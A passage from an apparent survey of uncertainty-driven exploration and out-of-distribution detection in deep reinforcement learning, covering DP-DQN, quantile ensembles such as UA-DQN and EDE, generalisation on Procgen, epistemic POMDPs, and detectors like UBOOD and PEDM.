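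Van der Vaart and colleagues also tried giving the agent a nearly correct likelihood. For each MinAtar game, they fitted a flexible distribution to the TD errors of an agent that had already learned to play well, then trained a new agent with it. This distribution would not be available in practice. The new agent learned nothing in Asterix. In the other games, $T = 1$ now beat $T = 0$, but every agent did much worse than it had with a Gaussian likelihood. The cold posterior effect disappeared largely because the cold agents got worse. The likelihood is also the training loss, and they had predicted that one with a very sharp peak would be hard to optimise, especially early in training, when TD errors are large.

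Changing the prior was more successful. The second-layer weights of networks trained on 18 environments had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution fitted them much better. Replacing the Gaussian prior with a Laplace prior of the same standard deviation raised scores at $T = 1$ without retuning. A learned prior, fitted separately to the weights of each layer in networks trained on environments outside MinAtar, raised them further. In Space Invaders, Freeway and Asterix, its scores almost matched those at $T = 0$.

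The better priors made little difference at $T = 0$, so they seem to have improved the posterior rather than just acting as better penalties on the weights. But all these experiments measure reward in the training environment. An agent that explores by sampling from its posterior loses reward when that posterior is wide, so the temperature that earns the most reward may not be the best one for recognising unfamiliar states.

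### A prior made of invented experience

A prior on weights is hard to choose because few people have beliefs about individual weights. Vashishtha's DP-DQN, published in October 2026, puts the prior on the process that generates the data. It uses a Dirichlet process, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions. A draw from its posterior is a weighted mixture of recorded transitions and invented ones. Training a network on that mixture gives one sampled value function:

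$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i} w_i\,\delta_i^2 + W\sum_{j=1}^{50} q_j\,\tilde\delta_j^2$$

Here $\delta_i$ and $\tilde\delta_j$ are the TD errors on recorded and invented transitions. The agent draws the weights $q_j$ by repeatedly breaking a random fraction off what remains of a stick of length 1. It draws the total weight $W$ of the invented data from a Beta distribution with mean $4/(4+N)$ and splits the rest at random into the weights $w_i$. On a 20 by 20 Deep Sea grid, the agent trains for ten gradient steps before each episode.

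In the exact posterior, $N$ is the number of recorded transitions. After 100,000 of them, the invented data would have an average weight of 0.00004, and the agent would stop exploring even if all its experience consisted of the same few failures. DP-DQN therefore increases $N$ according to how large the TD errors are relative to their usual size. If $N$ has only reached 12, the invented data still have an average weight of 0.25. This is a sensible way to discount repeated experience, but the agent no longer samples from the exact Dirichlet process posterior.

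On 50 by 50 grids, DP-DQN needed 1,925 episodes on average (standard deviation 184 over six seeds), about three times as many as on 20 by 20 grids. Across 30 grid sizes from 10 to 50, the number of episodes grew roughly as $N^{1.45}$, where $N$ is now the side of the grid, compared with about $N^3$ for ensembles with random priors. The network was larger for the larger grids, with two hidden layers of 64 units instead of one of 20.

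These results depend on the optimism of the invented rewards. An untried action appeared to give a reward of 0.5 on average, far more than the small penalty for moving right. When Vashishtha used invented rewards with a mean of zero, DP-DQN failed on every 20 by 20 grid. When he used the largest of ten such draws, which has a mean of about 1.5 standard deviations, it succeeded in every run. BDQN's prior also has a mean of zero, so its failure on Deep Sea may not be due entirely to its fixed features. However, random prior functions are not optimistic on average either, and ensembles that use them solve the task.

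DP-DQN also needs a way to generate plausible states. On Deep Sea it sampled uniformly from a list of every valid position, but no such list exists for Atari screens. On a ten-state corridor task, the generated rewards averaged 1 for moving towards the goal and 0 for moving away, so the prior already favoured the correct actions. DP-DQN's quick success there is therefore weak evidence that it explores well.

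Vashishtha did not test the agent in an environment that changed after training. Invented rewards make unfamiliar actions look attractive, which helps the agent explore but could be harmful after such a change. A cautious agent would need a different prior, or a decision rule that penalises uncertainty. When the invented rewards averaged −1, the agent got stuck in most runs of a simple river-swimming task, collecting a small safe reward and never reaching the larger one upstream.

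## Exploring with quantile ensembles and playing unseen levels

An agent that is optimistic about unfamiliar actions sees more of its training environment, and what it sees may help it after the environment changes. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this idea on agents that train on a fixed set of game levels and then play new ones. Training on many levels makes uncertainty harder to measure because the same screen can have different values in different levels, so returns vary even when the agent has plenty of data. Their agent uses an ensemble of quantile networks to separate this variation from uncertainty caused by a lack of experience.

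### Learning a spread of returns

For each action, quantile regression DQN (QR-DQN) outputs $N$ numbers instead of a single Q-value. Each number estimates one quantile of the return. For example, three quarters of returns fall below the 0.75 quantile. The average of the $N$ outputs serves as the Q-value.

To learn the quantile for a fraction $\tau$, the network minimises

$$\rho_\tau(u) = u\left(\tau - \mathbb{1}[u<0]\right)$$

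where $u$ is the target minus the prediction and $\mathbb{1}[u<0]$ is 1 when $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. At $\tau = 0.75$, a target above the prediction costs 0.75 per unit of error and a target below it costs 0.25. These costs balance when a quarter of the targets lie above the prediction, which is the definition of the 0.75 quantile.

The TD target is also a set of $N$ numbers. The frozen network picks the next action whose quantiles have the highest average. Discounting each of that action's quantiles and adding the reward gives one target. Every output trains against all $N$ targets.

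The spread of a single network's outputs reflects randomness in the returns when the state is familiar. In an unfamiliar state the network has to extrapolate, so the spread does not reliably measure either that randomness or the uncertainty due to limited data.

### Splitting the variance in two

Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two by comparing several quantile networks drawn from an approximate posterior. Let $q_{ij}$ be the value that head $i$ of $M$ gives to quantile $j$, let $\bar q_j$ be the average of that quantile over the heads, and let $Q$ be the average of everything. Then

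$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(q_{ij}-\bar q_j)^2, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{ale}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(\bar q_j - Q)^2$$

The epistemic term measures how much the heads disagree about each quantile, and the aleatoric term measures how far apart the quantiles are after each is averaged across the heads. An example with two heads and three quantiles per head shows how both terms are calculated.

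| | 0.25 quantile | Median | 0.75 quantile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Head 2 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 10 |
| Average of the heads | 4 | 7 | 13 | 8 |
| Variance across the heads | 4 | 1 | 9 | 4.7 |

The epistemic variance is 4.7, the average of 4, 1 and 9. The aleatoric variance is 14, the variance of 4, 7 and 13. They add up to 18.7, the variance of all six outputs, and Clements and colleagues prove that this holds in general.

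The epistemic term includes disagreement about the shape of the distribution as well as uncertainty about the Q-value. The two heads' Q-values, 6 and 10, have a variance of 4, and the remaining 0.7 comes from disagreement about shape. Heads with outputs (4, 10, 16) and (8, 10, 12) both give a Q-value of 10 but still have an epistemic variance of 2.7. An agent that explores to reduce this term may therefore keep trying an action after its heads give the same Q-value for it.

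With only two networks, dividing by $M$ underestimates the spread of the posterior they came from. Clements and colleagues instead take half the average squared difference between the two networks' quantiles, which is 9.3 here, and use the covariance of the two sets of quantiles, 13.3, as the aleatoric variance. Both estimates are unbiased over draws from the posterior. Using more quantiles makes them more precise only if a network's errors on different quantiles are unrelated. If both networks overestimate every quantile, they will agree and the estimated epistemic uncertainty will be low. In a small regression test, networks with 10 units per hidden layer had strongly correlated outputs and gave poor uncertainty estimates, while networks with 100 units did much better.

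### Avoiding chance while seeking the unknown

Clements and colleagues built these estimates into an agent called UA-DQN, for "uncertainty-aware". It has one quantile network for the values and two more for the uncertainties. For each action it draws

$$\hat Q_a \sim \mathcal{N}\left(Q_a - \lambda\,\sigma_{\text{ale}},\; \beta\,\sigma^2_{\text{epi}}\right)$$

and it takes the action with the highest draw. The setting $\lambda$ penalises actions with unpredictable returns, and $\beta$ controls how much the agent explores.

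One test of UA-DQN used a 2 by 5 grid with a cliff. Each step subtracts one point and reaching the goal adds ten. Along the ledge, each windy tile has a 5% chance of knocking the agent off, which restarts the game. The ledge route has an expected return of 4.8, while the safe route always returns 4. Over 30 training runs, QR-DQN fell most often, because it took the ledge and also made random moves. UA-DQN with $\lambda = 0$ fell only because it took the ledge. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it learned to take the safe route, and it fell least when it used the covariance estimate. A version that instead used the spread of the learned quantiles overestimated the danger from chance and took longer to settle on the safe route.

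The agent gives up 0.8 points of expected return to avoid known risks, but its epistemic uncertainty draws it towards actions it knows little about. The environment did not change after training, so the experiment provides no evidence about caution under distribution shift.

On the five MinAtar games, UA-DQN with $\lambda = 0$ scored significantly higher than QR-DQN, which beat DQN and Bootstrapped DQN. Clements and colleagues trained ten agents per game for five million steps, after tuning the exploration settings on Breakout alone. At the end of training, 10 to 20% of UA-DQN's actions still differed from the highest-valued action. QR-DQN scored worse when it made more random moves, so UA-DQN probably chose better moments to explore.

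UA-DQN no longer has the best MinAtar results. *Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (2024) reports that CEQR-DQN, whose network outputs a distribution over its predictions, learned faster and scored higher than UA-DQN. The games in that comparison had no sticky actions, so they were less random than usual.

The two uncertainty networks in UA-DQN train on the same TD targets. As a result, uncertainty about later states does not propagate to earlier ones, as is also the case in BDQN. Clements and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only "one-step" uncertainty, which can still identify rarely tried actions.

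### A grid where only the start changes

Jiang and colleagues first studied generalisation without a neural network. On a 5 by 5 grid, the agent always starts training in one corner, four moves along an edge from the goal. The agent gains 2 points for reaching the goal and loses 0.04 for every other move. At test time the agent starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal, eight moves away, and everything else stays the same.

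One agent used $\epsilon$-greedy exploration. The other added a bonus to each Q-value, so that it chose the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $t$ is the total number of steps so far and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. Both agents stored a separate value for every state and action, trained for 1,000 episodes and always took the highest-valued action when tested. Jiang and colleagues ran each setting 100 times and chose the value of $\epsilon$ or $c$ that gave the best test results.

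Both agents quickly learned the best route from the training start. From the new start, the agent with the bonus reliably found the best route, while the $\epsilon$-greedy agent did worse and its results varied widely, even when 90% of its moves were random. The best training route uses only one edge of the grid, so an agent can master training without learning much about the other cells. The bonus grows in neglected cells, so the agent keeps visiting them after it has solved the training task.

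A second test, on a 7 by 7 grid, kept the start and goal the same but changed the dynamics. At test time, wind blew the agent two cells off course with probability 40%. The agent with the bonus again did better, because it had already learned what to do in the cells where the wind put it. It did not have to detect the wind or respond cautiously.

Policy gradient and Sarsa($\lambda$), which learn from whole episodes, also beat $\epsilon$-greedy Q-learning from the new start, although neither matched the agent with the exploration bonus. Their updates reach every state on a successful path at once, whereas one-step Q-learning may need many visits to pass a reward back to the start.

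### From counts to an ensemble

An agent that plays from images rarely sees exactly the same state twice, so it cannot rely on counting visits to each state. Jiang and colleagues' Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE) instead uses the epistemic variance of a quantile ensemble. Five heads share the layers that process the image, and each outputs 200 quantiles per action. The heads start from different random weights and train on different batches from the same replay buffer. Each head has its own TD target, so uncertainty about later states can reach earlier ones, unlike in UA-DQN.

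Only one randomly chosen head sends gradients into the shared layers at each update, which keeps those layers from learning faster than the heads. Bootstrapped DQN scaled the gradients down for the same reason.

Sixty-four copies of the agent play in parallel, and copy $k$ takes the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + \varphi\,\lambda^{\,1+\frac{k}{K-1}\alpha}\;\sigma_{\text{epi}}(s,a)$$

where $K$ is the number of copies and $\lambda$ is now a number between 0 and 1. With the published settings of $\varphi = 30$, $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 7$, the multiplier on the standard deviation falls from about 18 for the most adventurous copy to about 0.5 for the least. Some copies therefore keep collecting unusual experience late in training, when the others mostly repeat what works.

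### Results on Procgen and Crafter

Procgen is a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels that differ in layout and appearance. Jiang and colleagues trained each agent on 200 levels per game for 25 million steps and tested it on the full range of levels, with five runs per game. They tuned EDE's settings on only one game, BigFish. EDE's median normalised score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the best earlier value-based method on Procgen. Its interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, was more than twice as high.

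The gains were uneven. The table shows scores on six games for EDE, PPO and IDAAC. The last two train a policy network to choose actions directly. PPO is a standard method of this kind, and IDAAC builds on it and discourages the policy from using features that do not carry over between levels.

| Game | PPO, test levels | IDAAC, test levels | EDE, test levels | EDE, training levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
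| BigFish | 3.7 | 18.5 | 22.1 | 27.5 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 37.0 | 49.6 | 46.9 |
| Dodgeball | 1.6 | 3.2 | 13.3 | 15.9 |
| Heist | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 7.2 |
| Maze | 5.5 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| Miner | 8.4 | 9.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

EDE's failures have different causes. In Miner, it hardly learned to play even the training levels. In Heist, where the agent must collect keys to open doors, it did well on the training levels but lost most of that ability on new ones. Jiang and colleagues report that EDE matched or beat IDAAC in aggregate, but IDAAC has the higher test score in 11 of the 16 games in their full table. The IDAAC results in that table were obtained with settings tuned for each game, which partly explains the difference.

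EDE also did well on Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode. After one million steps it scored 11.7%, compared with 4.3% for Rainbow, a DQN variant that combines several improvements. A specialised network with about a hundred times as many parameters scored 12.1%. Crafter has no separate test levels, so the result measures how well an agent learns across many different worlds. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gain over Rainbow to exploration, but they also changed how the network represents returns, doubled the batch size and removed prioritised replay, which favours transitions with large errors.

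EDE uses uncertainty only to collect training data, so its improvement on new levels comes from wider experience in training. On a new level, high uncertainty does not make the agent slow down, avoid a risky action or ask for help.

That experience might teach the agent about situations that matter only in other levels, as on the grid, or it might help the agent learn the training levels better and carry that skill over. Jiang and colleagues compared seven earlier algorithms and found that in many Procgen games, the algorithms with higher training scores also had higher test scores. They accept that both explanations may be true, and the Procgen results do not distinguish between them.

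### Why two other ensembles did worse than plain DQN

On unseen Procgen levels, Bootstrapped DQN and a DQN with an upper-confidence-bound bonus from an ensemble both scored lower than a plain DQN with $\epsilon$-greedy exploration. The same kind of bonus did improve QR-DQN. Varying the amount of exploration between copies of the agent also helped, but less than the bonus did. EDE, which combines the two, scored highest.

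Jiang and colleagues argue that an ensemble of ordinary DQNs mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Returns vary widely between levels, so the agent may keep revisiting states that are merely unpredictable. They tested this by giving QR-DQN a bonus based on the total variance instead of the epistemic part. This version did significantly worse on both training and test levels.

This shows that including aleatoric variance in the bonus is harmful, but it does not fully explain why the ordinary ensembles failed. Each head of an ordinary ensemble estimates a mean, and although noisy returns delay agreement between the heads, they should still agree on that mean given enough data.

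Other differences may have contributed. The DQN ensemble used the same bonus multiplier of 30 as the quantile version, although the two ensembles' spreads may be on different scales. Members of a Bootstrapped DQN can also perform worse because they learn mostly from one another's data, as Lin and colleagues found on Atari. A method's success on Deep Sea or Atari does not establish that it will help an agent learn from many levels.

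### Newer value-based agents

Other value-based agents have since made progress on Procgen without EDE's bonus. *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) added six improvements to Rainbow, including a larger image-processing network. The resulting agent, BTR, explores with random moves and trainable noise on its weights. After 200 million frames, it beat a version of Rainbow with a wider network than BTR's, and it trained in 8 hours instead of 41. Clark and colleagues did not design BTR for Procgen and say it does not compete with the best methods there. They did not compare it with EDE.

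*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) allows a closer comparison with EDE. Its agent is also an ensemble of quantile networks, but it averages their values and explores $\epsilon$-greedily. The method is mainly designed to keep TD targets from growing out of control. After training on 200 levels for 25 million steps, as EDE did, the agent had mean and median normalised scores of 0.40 on unseen levels, compared with 0.33 and 0.38 for PPO. Converting EDE's published scores to the same scale gives a mean of about 0.34 and a median of about 0.39.

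EDE is therefore no longer clearly ahead of other value-based methods, and an agent can reach a similar score without using uncertainty to explore. The newer agent made large gains in BigFish, Dodgeball and StarPilot, where EDE is also strong. Some of EDE's advantage in these games may therefore come from averaging several quantile networks, which makes the values more stable. The newer agent still had difficulty with Chaser, Heist and Maze, three of the four games where Jiang and colleagues found value-based methods well behind.

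### Why a posterior over Q-values is not enough

Maze and Heist may need a different kind of policy as well as better training. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) explains why with the example of a robot that feeds otters in a zoo it has never visited. The robot can follow a map to the otters, or it can look through the windows of every enclosure, a method that works 95% of the time. It learns to read every map perfectly in the training zoos, so following the map is always the better choice there. But if it misreads one in five new maps, looking through the windows is the better choice in a new zoo.

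They formalise this as an "epistemic POMDP". A partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see everything that determines what happens next. Here the hidden fact is which environment the agent is in. Each episode draws an environment $M$ from the posterior given the training data $\mathcal{D}$, and $M$ stays fixed until the episode ends. If the prior is right, a policy's expected return at test time is

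$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M \mid \mathcal{D})}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is its return in environment $M$. The policy that maximises this average can differ from the best policy in every individual environment.

An accurate posterior over Q-values would be enough if the zookeeper averaged the values of each action. Going to the enclosure marked on the map would average 0.8, and looking through the windows would average 0.95. Thompson sampling would fail because in every sampled zoo, some enclosure is certain to contain the otters and has a value of 1.

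Even averaging fails in a second example. Ghosh and colleagues turned image classification into a game in which the agent guesses the label of a pictured piece of clothing. Each wrong guess costs one point, and the episode continues until the agent guesses correctly. A trained DQN that guessed wrong on a new picture repeated the same guess indefinitely, because the picture, and therefore its Q-values, had not changed. Two simple changes, guessing at random after the first mistake and trying the labels in order of confidence, gave better test results with the same training performance.

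Suppose the agent's posterior for a new picture is exactly right and gives "shirt" a probability of 0.64 and "coat" 0.36. In each environment sampled from this posterior, the correct label has a Q-value of 0 and the wrong one has a Q-value of −1, because the best policy for that environment would guess correctly on the next turn. The mean Q-values are therefore −0.36 for "shirt" and −0.64 for "coat", and both have a standard deviation of 0.48.

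| Decision rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest mean, upper bound or lower bound | Never finishes on 36% of such pictures |
| Thompson sampling, one draw per episode | Never finishes on 46% |
| Thompson sampling, a new draw for each guess | 1.00 wrong guesses on average |
| Best random rule without memory | 0.96 wrong guesses on average |
| Trying "shirt", then "coat" | 0.36 wrong guesses on average |

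Ghosh and colleagues derive the best memoryless rule, which chooses each label with probability proportional to the square root of its posterior probability. That gives 57% for "shirt" and 43% for "coat". Process of elimination is much better but requires the agent to remember its earlier guesses. Keeping one draw for a whole episode is the worst choice here, although it is essential on Deep Sea.

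More accurate uncertainty estimates would not fix this. Every sampled Q-function is computed as if the agent will know the environment from the next step on, so its values leave out the benefit of being able to adapt when a guess fails. The agent needs values that depend on its history within the episode, or at least a suitable amount of randomness. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that adding the same kind of randomness everywhere can fail badly, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is. In a maze, for example, the agent should act decisively on familiar layouts and wander only when it does not know the way.

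In one of EDE's experiments, Jiang and colleagues gave a DQN the identity of the training level it was playing, and its training performance did not improve. Uncertainty about the level is therefore probably not the main obstacle to learning Procgen's training levels. It could still matter on new levels, where the agent has to work out an unfamiliar layout.

### Exploring when the ensemble disagrees

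Ghosh and colleagues turned their argument into an algorithm called LEEP, which trains four PPO policies on different random samples of the training levels. The final policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If two policies put all their probability on different actions, the agent therefore chooses between those actions at random. A penalty in training keeps the four policies from becoming too different. On unseen levels, LEEP beat PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish.

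In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) trained a separate policy to explore instead of relying on random moves, which search a maze inefficiently. The policy has a memory and earns a reward for reaching screens unlike those it has already seen in the episode. After training on 200 mazes, it did only 1.7% worse on new mazes than on the training mazes, while a policy trained to reach the goal did 38.8% worse.

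ExpGen combines an exploring policy with an ensemble of ten policies trained on the game's own rewards. The agent takes an action when enough of the ten agree on it. Otherwise, it follows the exploring policy for a random number of steps, which may lead it to a place where the ensemble agrees again. With PPO as the base method, ExpGen solved 83% of new mazes and 74% of new Heist levels. Its score in Heist was 7.4, compared with 2.4 for PPO and 4.5 for LEEP. A single policy trained on a mixture of the exploration and game rewards did better than PPO in Maze but worse than ExpGen.

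ExpGen is direct evidence that acting on uncertainty at test time can raise rewards on unfamiliar levels. However, it measures disagreement between policies rather than between Q-values, and its benefits depend on the game. With PPO it scored 6.0 in BigFish and 2.9 in Dodgeball, far below EDE's 22.1 and 13.3. Combining it with IDAAC raised the BigFish score to 18.5, but the Dodgeball score was still only 2.8. Exploring widely in training and exploring further on the new level thus seem to help in different games, so combining EDE with ExpGen would be worth testing.

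Exploring in response to uncertainty is reasonable in a maze, where a wrong turn only wastes time, but Zisselman and colleagues warn that in other settings a single wrong action can be disastrous. They suggest adding an ensemble that estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much better or worse it is than the policy's usual behaviour, so that the agent can rule out dangerous actions before it explores.

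## Detecting unfamiliar states from disagreement about value

If the heads of a multi-head DQN disagree about the value of the action the agent is about to take, the agent may be in a state unlike any it has encountered. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using the agent's own value estimates and no separate detector. They relied on an earlier result that, in regression, epistemic uncertainty is roughly inversely proportional to the density of the training data.

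### The mirrored grid

The test environment is a grid 12 cells wide and 4 high, with a wall between its left and right halves. In training, the agent starts at a random position on the left and must reach a random goal on the right. It loses one point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. The mirrored grid, used only in testing, swaps the two sides.

The network takes three maps as input, marking the agent, the goal and the walls. The agent crosses into the right half during training, so its position there is familiar, but a goal on the left is new. The inputs that mark such a goal are always zero in training, so prediction errors never adjust the weights attached to them. In the mirrored grid, these untrained weights affect every later layer. This is a fairly easy test, since a detector could pass it just by checking which side the goal is on.

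Sedlmeier and colleagues compared four DQNs, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. Two used dropout, one at a fixed rate of 5% and the other at a learned rate (concrete dropout), and made ten forward passes per estimate. The other two each had ten bootstrap heads, and one of them added a random prior function. Each head trained on about a fifth of the data. The researchers measured the uncertainty of the chosen actions at points during 10,000 training episodes and averaged it over 30 runs in each grid.

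For both bootstrap networks, uncertainty fell in the training grid as they gained experience and was higher in the mirrored grid throughout training. Adding the prior widened the gap. With both kinds of dropout, uncertainty was sometimes higher in the mirrored grid, especially early on, but later it was higher in the training grid. Uncertainty also did not reliably fall in the training grid with either kind of dropout. This is less surprising for dropout at a fixed rate, where the spread need not shrink with data, than for concrete dropout.

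These are averages over whole episodes, which can differ clearly even when the scores of individual states overlap. The experiment therefore does not show how often a single state flagged as unfamiliar would in fact be unfamiliar.

### Setting a threshold

An alarm needs a cut-off. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a framework called UBOOD, which calculates one from the training data alone:

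$$c = \bar U + \sigma_U$$

Here $\bar U$ and $\sigma_U$ are the mean and standard deviation of the uncertainty over the states and actions seen in training. UBOOD classifies anything with an uncertainty above $c$ as OOD. If five familiar states have uncertainties of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7, the mean is 3, the standard deviation is 2.1 and the threshold is 5.1, so the state with uncertainty 7 is a false alarm. If the uncertainties are normally distributed, the rule flags about 16% of familiar states, which is about 16 false alarms in a 100-step episode.

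The tests of UBOOD used shifts of increasing strength. In the grid, seven altered versions move the range of starting columns right and the range of goal columns left, one column at a time, until the two have swapped places. The second environment is a version of LunarLander, in which the agent lands a rocket on a pad. The pad is in the upper left during training, and five altered versions move it progressively towards the lower right.

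The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of OOD states that raise an alarm. Sedlmeier and colleagues reported scores for the first five shifts in each environment.

| Source of uncertainty | F1 on the grid | F1 on LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap heads, with or without priors | 0.674 on the smallest shift, 0.958 on the fifth | Up to 0.903, with priors, on the largest shift |
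| Concrete dropout, 40 or 80 passes | 0.020 to 0.738 | 0.280 to 0.484 |

The bootstrap scores rose with the size of the shift, while the dropout scores followed no clear pattern. But F1 also depends on the share of test states that are OOD, $p$. A detector that flags every state has a recall of 1 and a precision of $p$, so its F1 score is $2p/(1+p)$. If half the states are OOD, this detector scores 0.67, about the same as the lowest bootstrap score. If agents that get lost produce longer episodes, so that 90% of the states come from the altered grid, the same detector scores 0.95. Longer episodes could therefore account for some of the bootstrap's improvement on larger shifts.

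The OOD labels are also doubtful when the shift is small. In the first altered grid, four of the five starting columns and four of the five goal columns also occur in training, so about 64% of its starting layouts could have come from the training grid. UBOOD's evaluation still counts every state in it as OOD. By the fifth altered grid, neither range overlaps with training, so the high bootstrap scores there are better evidence that disagreement detects unfamiliar states.

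Sedlmeier and colleagues also found that as the grid changed, the average uncertainty of the bootstrap heads rose and the average return fell. With concrete dropout, uncertainty dropped sharply between the second and third altered grids, even though the return also fell. The bootstrap result is encouraging, but it is based on averages across grids. Both averages could change with the size of the shift even if, within any one grid, the agent did no worse in the episodes where it was most uncertain.

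### Changed physics and corrupted images

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a wider set of tests from three standard tasks. They trained DQNs on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and on the video game Pong. For Pendulum, which has continuous actions, they used DDPG, which trains a separate policy network. They changed gravity, masses, lengths and forces in CartPole and Pendulum, by up to a factor of ten in CartPole, and corrupted the images in Pong.

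The benchmark compares dropout, ensembles and DropConnect, a variant of dropout that switches off individual weights instead of whole units. The main results give the best AUROC from five trials, which overstates the methods' typical performance. With a CartPole pole four times the normal length, the best trials reached 0.993 for the ensemble and 0.987 for DropConnect, but the means were 0.883 and 0.880. No other altered CartPole has results for both methods. Dropout averaged between 0.685 and 0.712 on three other versions. All the Pendulum averages were below 0.7, with dropout slightly ahead.

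On Pong, the average AUROC depended on the kind of corruption. Each cell gives the mildest and the most severe level reported.

| Corruption | DropConnect | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.681 to 0.815 | 0.635 to 0.825 |
| Impulse noise (random black or white pixels) | 0.691 to 0.814 | 0.652 to 0.830 |
| Motion blur | 0.695 to 0.665 | 0.897 to 0.834 |
| Pixelation | 0.589 to 0.558 | 0.823 to 0.634 |

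The ensemble was much better at detecting blur and pixelation, while DropConnect was slightly better on mild noise. A larger shift does not always produce more disagreement. Severe blur and pixelation were harder to detect than milder versions, perhaps because they erase the ball and the networks assign similar values to the nearly empty screen that remains.

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that ensembles are the most consistent method, but the five trials may not have been independent. On pixelated Pong, the ensemble's AUROC was the same to three decimal places in every trial, which suggests that the trials reused the same networks. Later CartPole results from Charpentier and colleagues are also less favourable to ensembles.

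The benchmark includes only altered environments in which the trained agent failed, so it cannot measure false alarms on changes the agent handles well. The failures may also make detection easier. When a CartPole agent loses control, the pole tilts to angles a competent agent rarely sees. High disagreement at that point may reflect the falling pole rather than the changed gravity, and the alarm would then come too late to be of much use.

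### Missed shifts and false alarms

Disagreement about value cannot reveal that the dynamics have changed if the agent's surroundings still look familiar. If a dry road ices over without looking any different, heads that valued braking at about 10 will still agree on 10, even if braking now leads to a crash. The heads can also agree in a state that does look new. This can happen in ensembles without priors when the agent has never received a reward.

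Disagreement can also be harmless. Suppose that new paint on the walls leads three heads to give the following values.

| Action | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 14 | 6 | 3.3 |
| Right | 4 | 8 | 0 | 3.3 |

The heads give different estimates of future reward, but each rates left highest by six points. If left is still the right choice, an alarm based on the spread of values would interrupt an agent that was about to act correctly.

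*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) reports both kinds of error in a robotics experiment. Its three networks predict what a robot will see next as it pushes a block, so their disagreement is about the next observation, not Q-values. Khan and Šiljak changed the simulated world partway through 200 runs and compared each run with an otherwise identical one without the change. A slippery floor multiplied the error in the block's predicted position by 2.79, but the networks' disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal level. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting that didn't affect the physics raised disagreement by 13%.

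Khan and Šiljak attributed the failure to the networks not using the block's motion, the only clue that the floor had changed. When they removed all signs of that motion from the earlier frames, the predictions were about as accurate as before. They argue that a more diverse ensemble would not help, because its members would not use the motion either. However, the gap between the predicted and the actual next observation roughly doubled on the slippery floor.

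### Comparing predictions with outcomes

Detectors based on transitions use this gap. They learn to predict the next state from the current state and action, then measure how far the actual next state is from the prediction. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, proposed a detector of this kind along with an early set of benchmarks for changed dynamics. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced PEDM, an ensemble whose members each sample several possible next states $\hat s'_{m,k}$. In the version that later benchmarks use, the score is the smallest squared error among the samples:

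$$z = \min_{m,k} \left\lVert s' - \hat s'_{m,k} \right\rVert^2$$

If the samples predict that a braking car will stop at 2.9, 3.0 or 3.2 metres but it stops at 5, the score is the squared gap to the nearest prediction, $1.8^2 = 3.24$. Taking the minimum prevents false alarms when several outcomes are normal, because the outcome only has to match one sample. Unlike disagreement about value, this score can reveal ice on a road that looks dry, but only after the car has braked.

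A transition detector and a value detector can give opposite results for the same step. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, interpret each combination. If the value estimate is confident but the transition was improbable, either the environment has changed or its outcomes are highly random. If the value is uncertain but the transition was normal, the uncertainty must come from states further ahead. They classify this case as in-distribution. For a safety system, though, it may be the most useful alarm, because it comes before the agent reaches the unfamiliar states. Raising this alarm requires a method that carries uncertainty back from later states, as separate bootstrap heads do.

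Prashant and colleagues' own detector uses five autoencoders, networks that each compress and reconstruct the next state, given the previous one. It raises an alarm when all five reconstruction errors exceed a threshold set on familiar transitions. They say that this guarantees a chosen rate of detection, but setting the threshold this way can only control how often familiar transitions raise an alarm. A shift that left the reconstruction errors small would go undetected.

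They compared the detector with UBOOD and other methods on four tasks. The AUROC figures below are for the autoencoders and for UBOOD, which used dropout here. The "rare states" come from the unaltered environment.

| Task | Rare states, UBOOD | Rare states, autoencoders | Changed physics, UBOOD | Changed physics, autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.850 | 0.852 | 0.583 | 0.714 |
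| Ant (a four-legged robot) | 0.877 | 0.936 | 0.376 | 0.860 |
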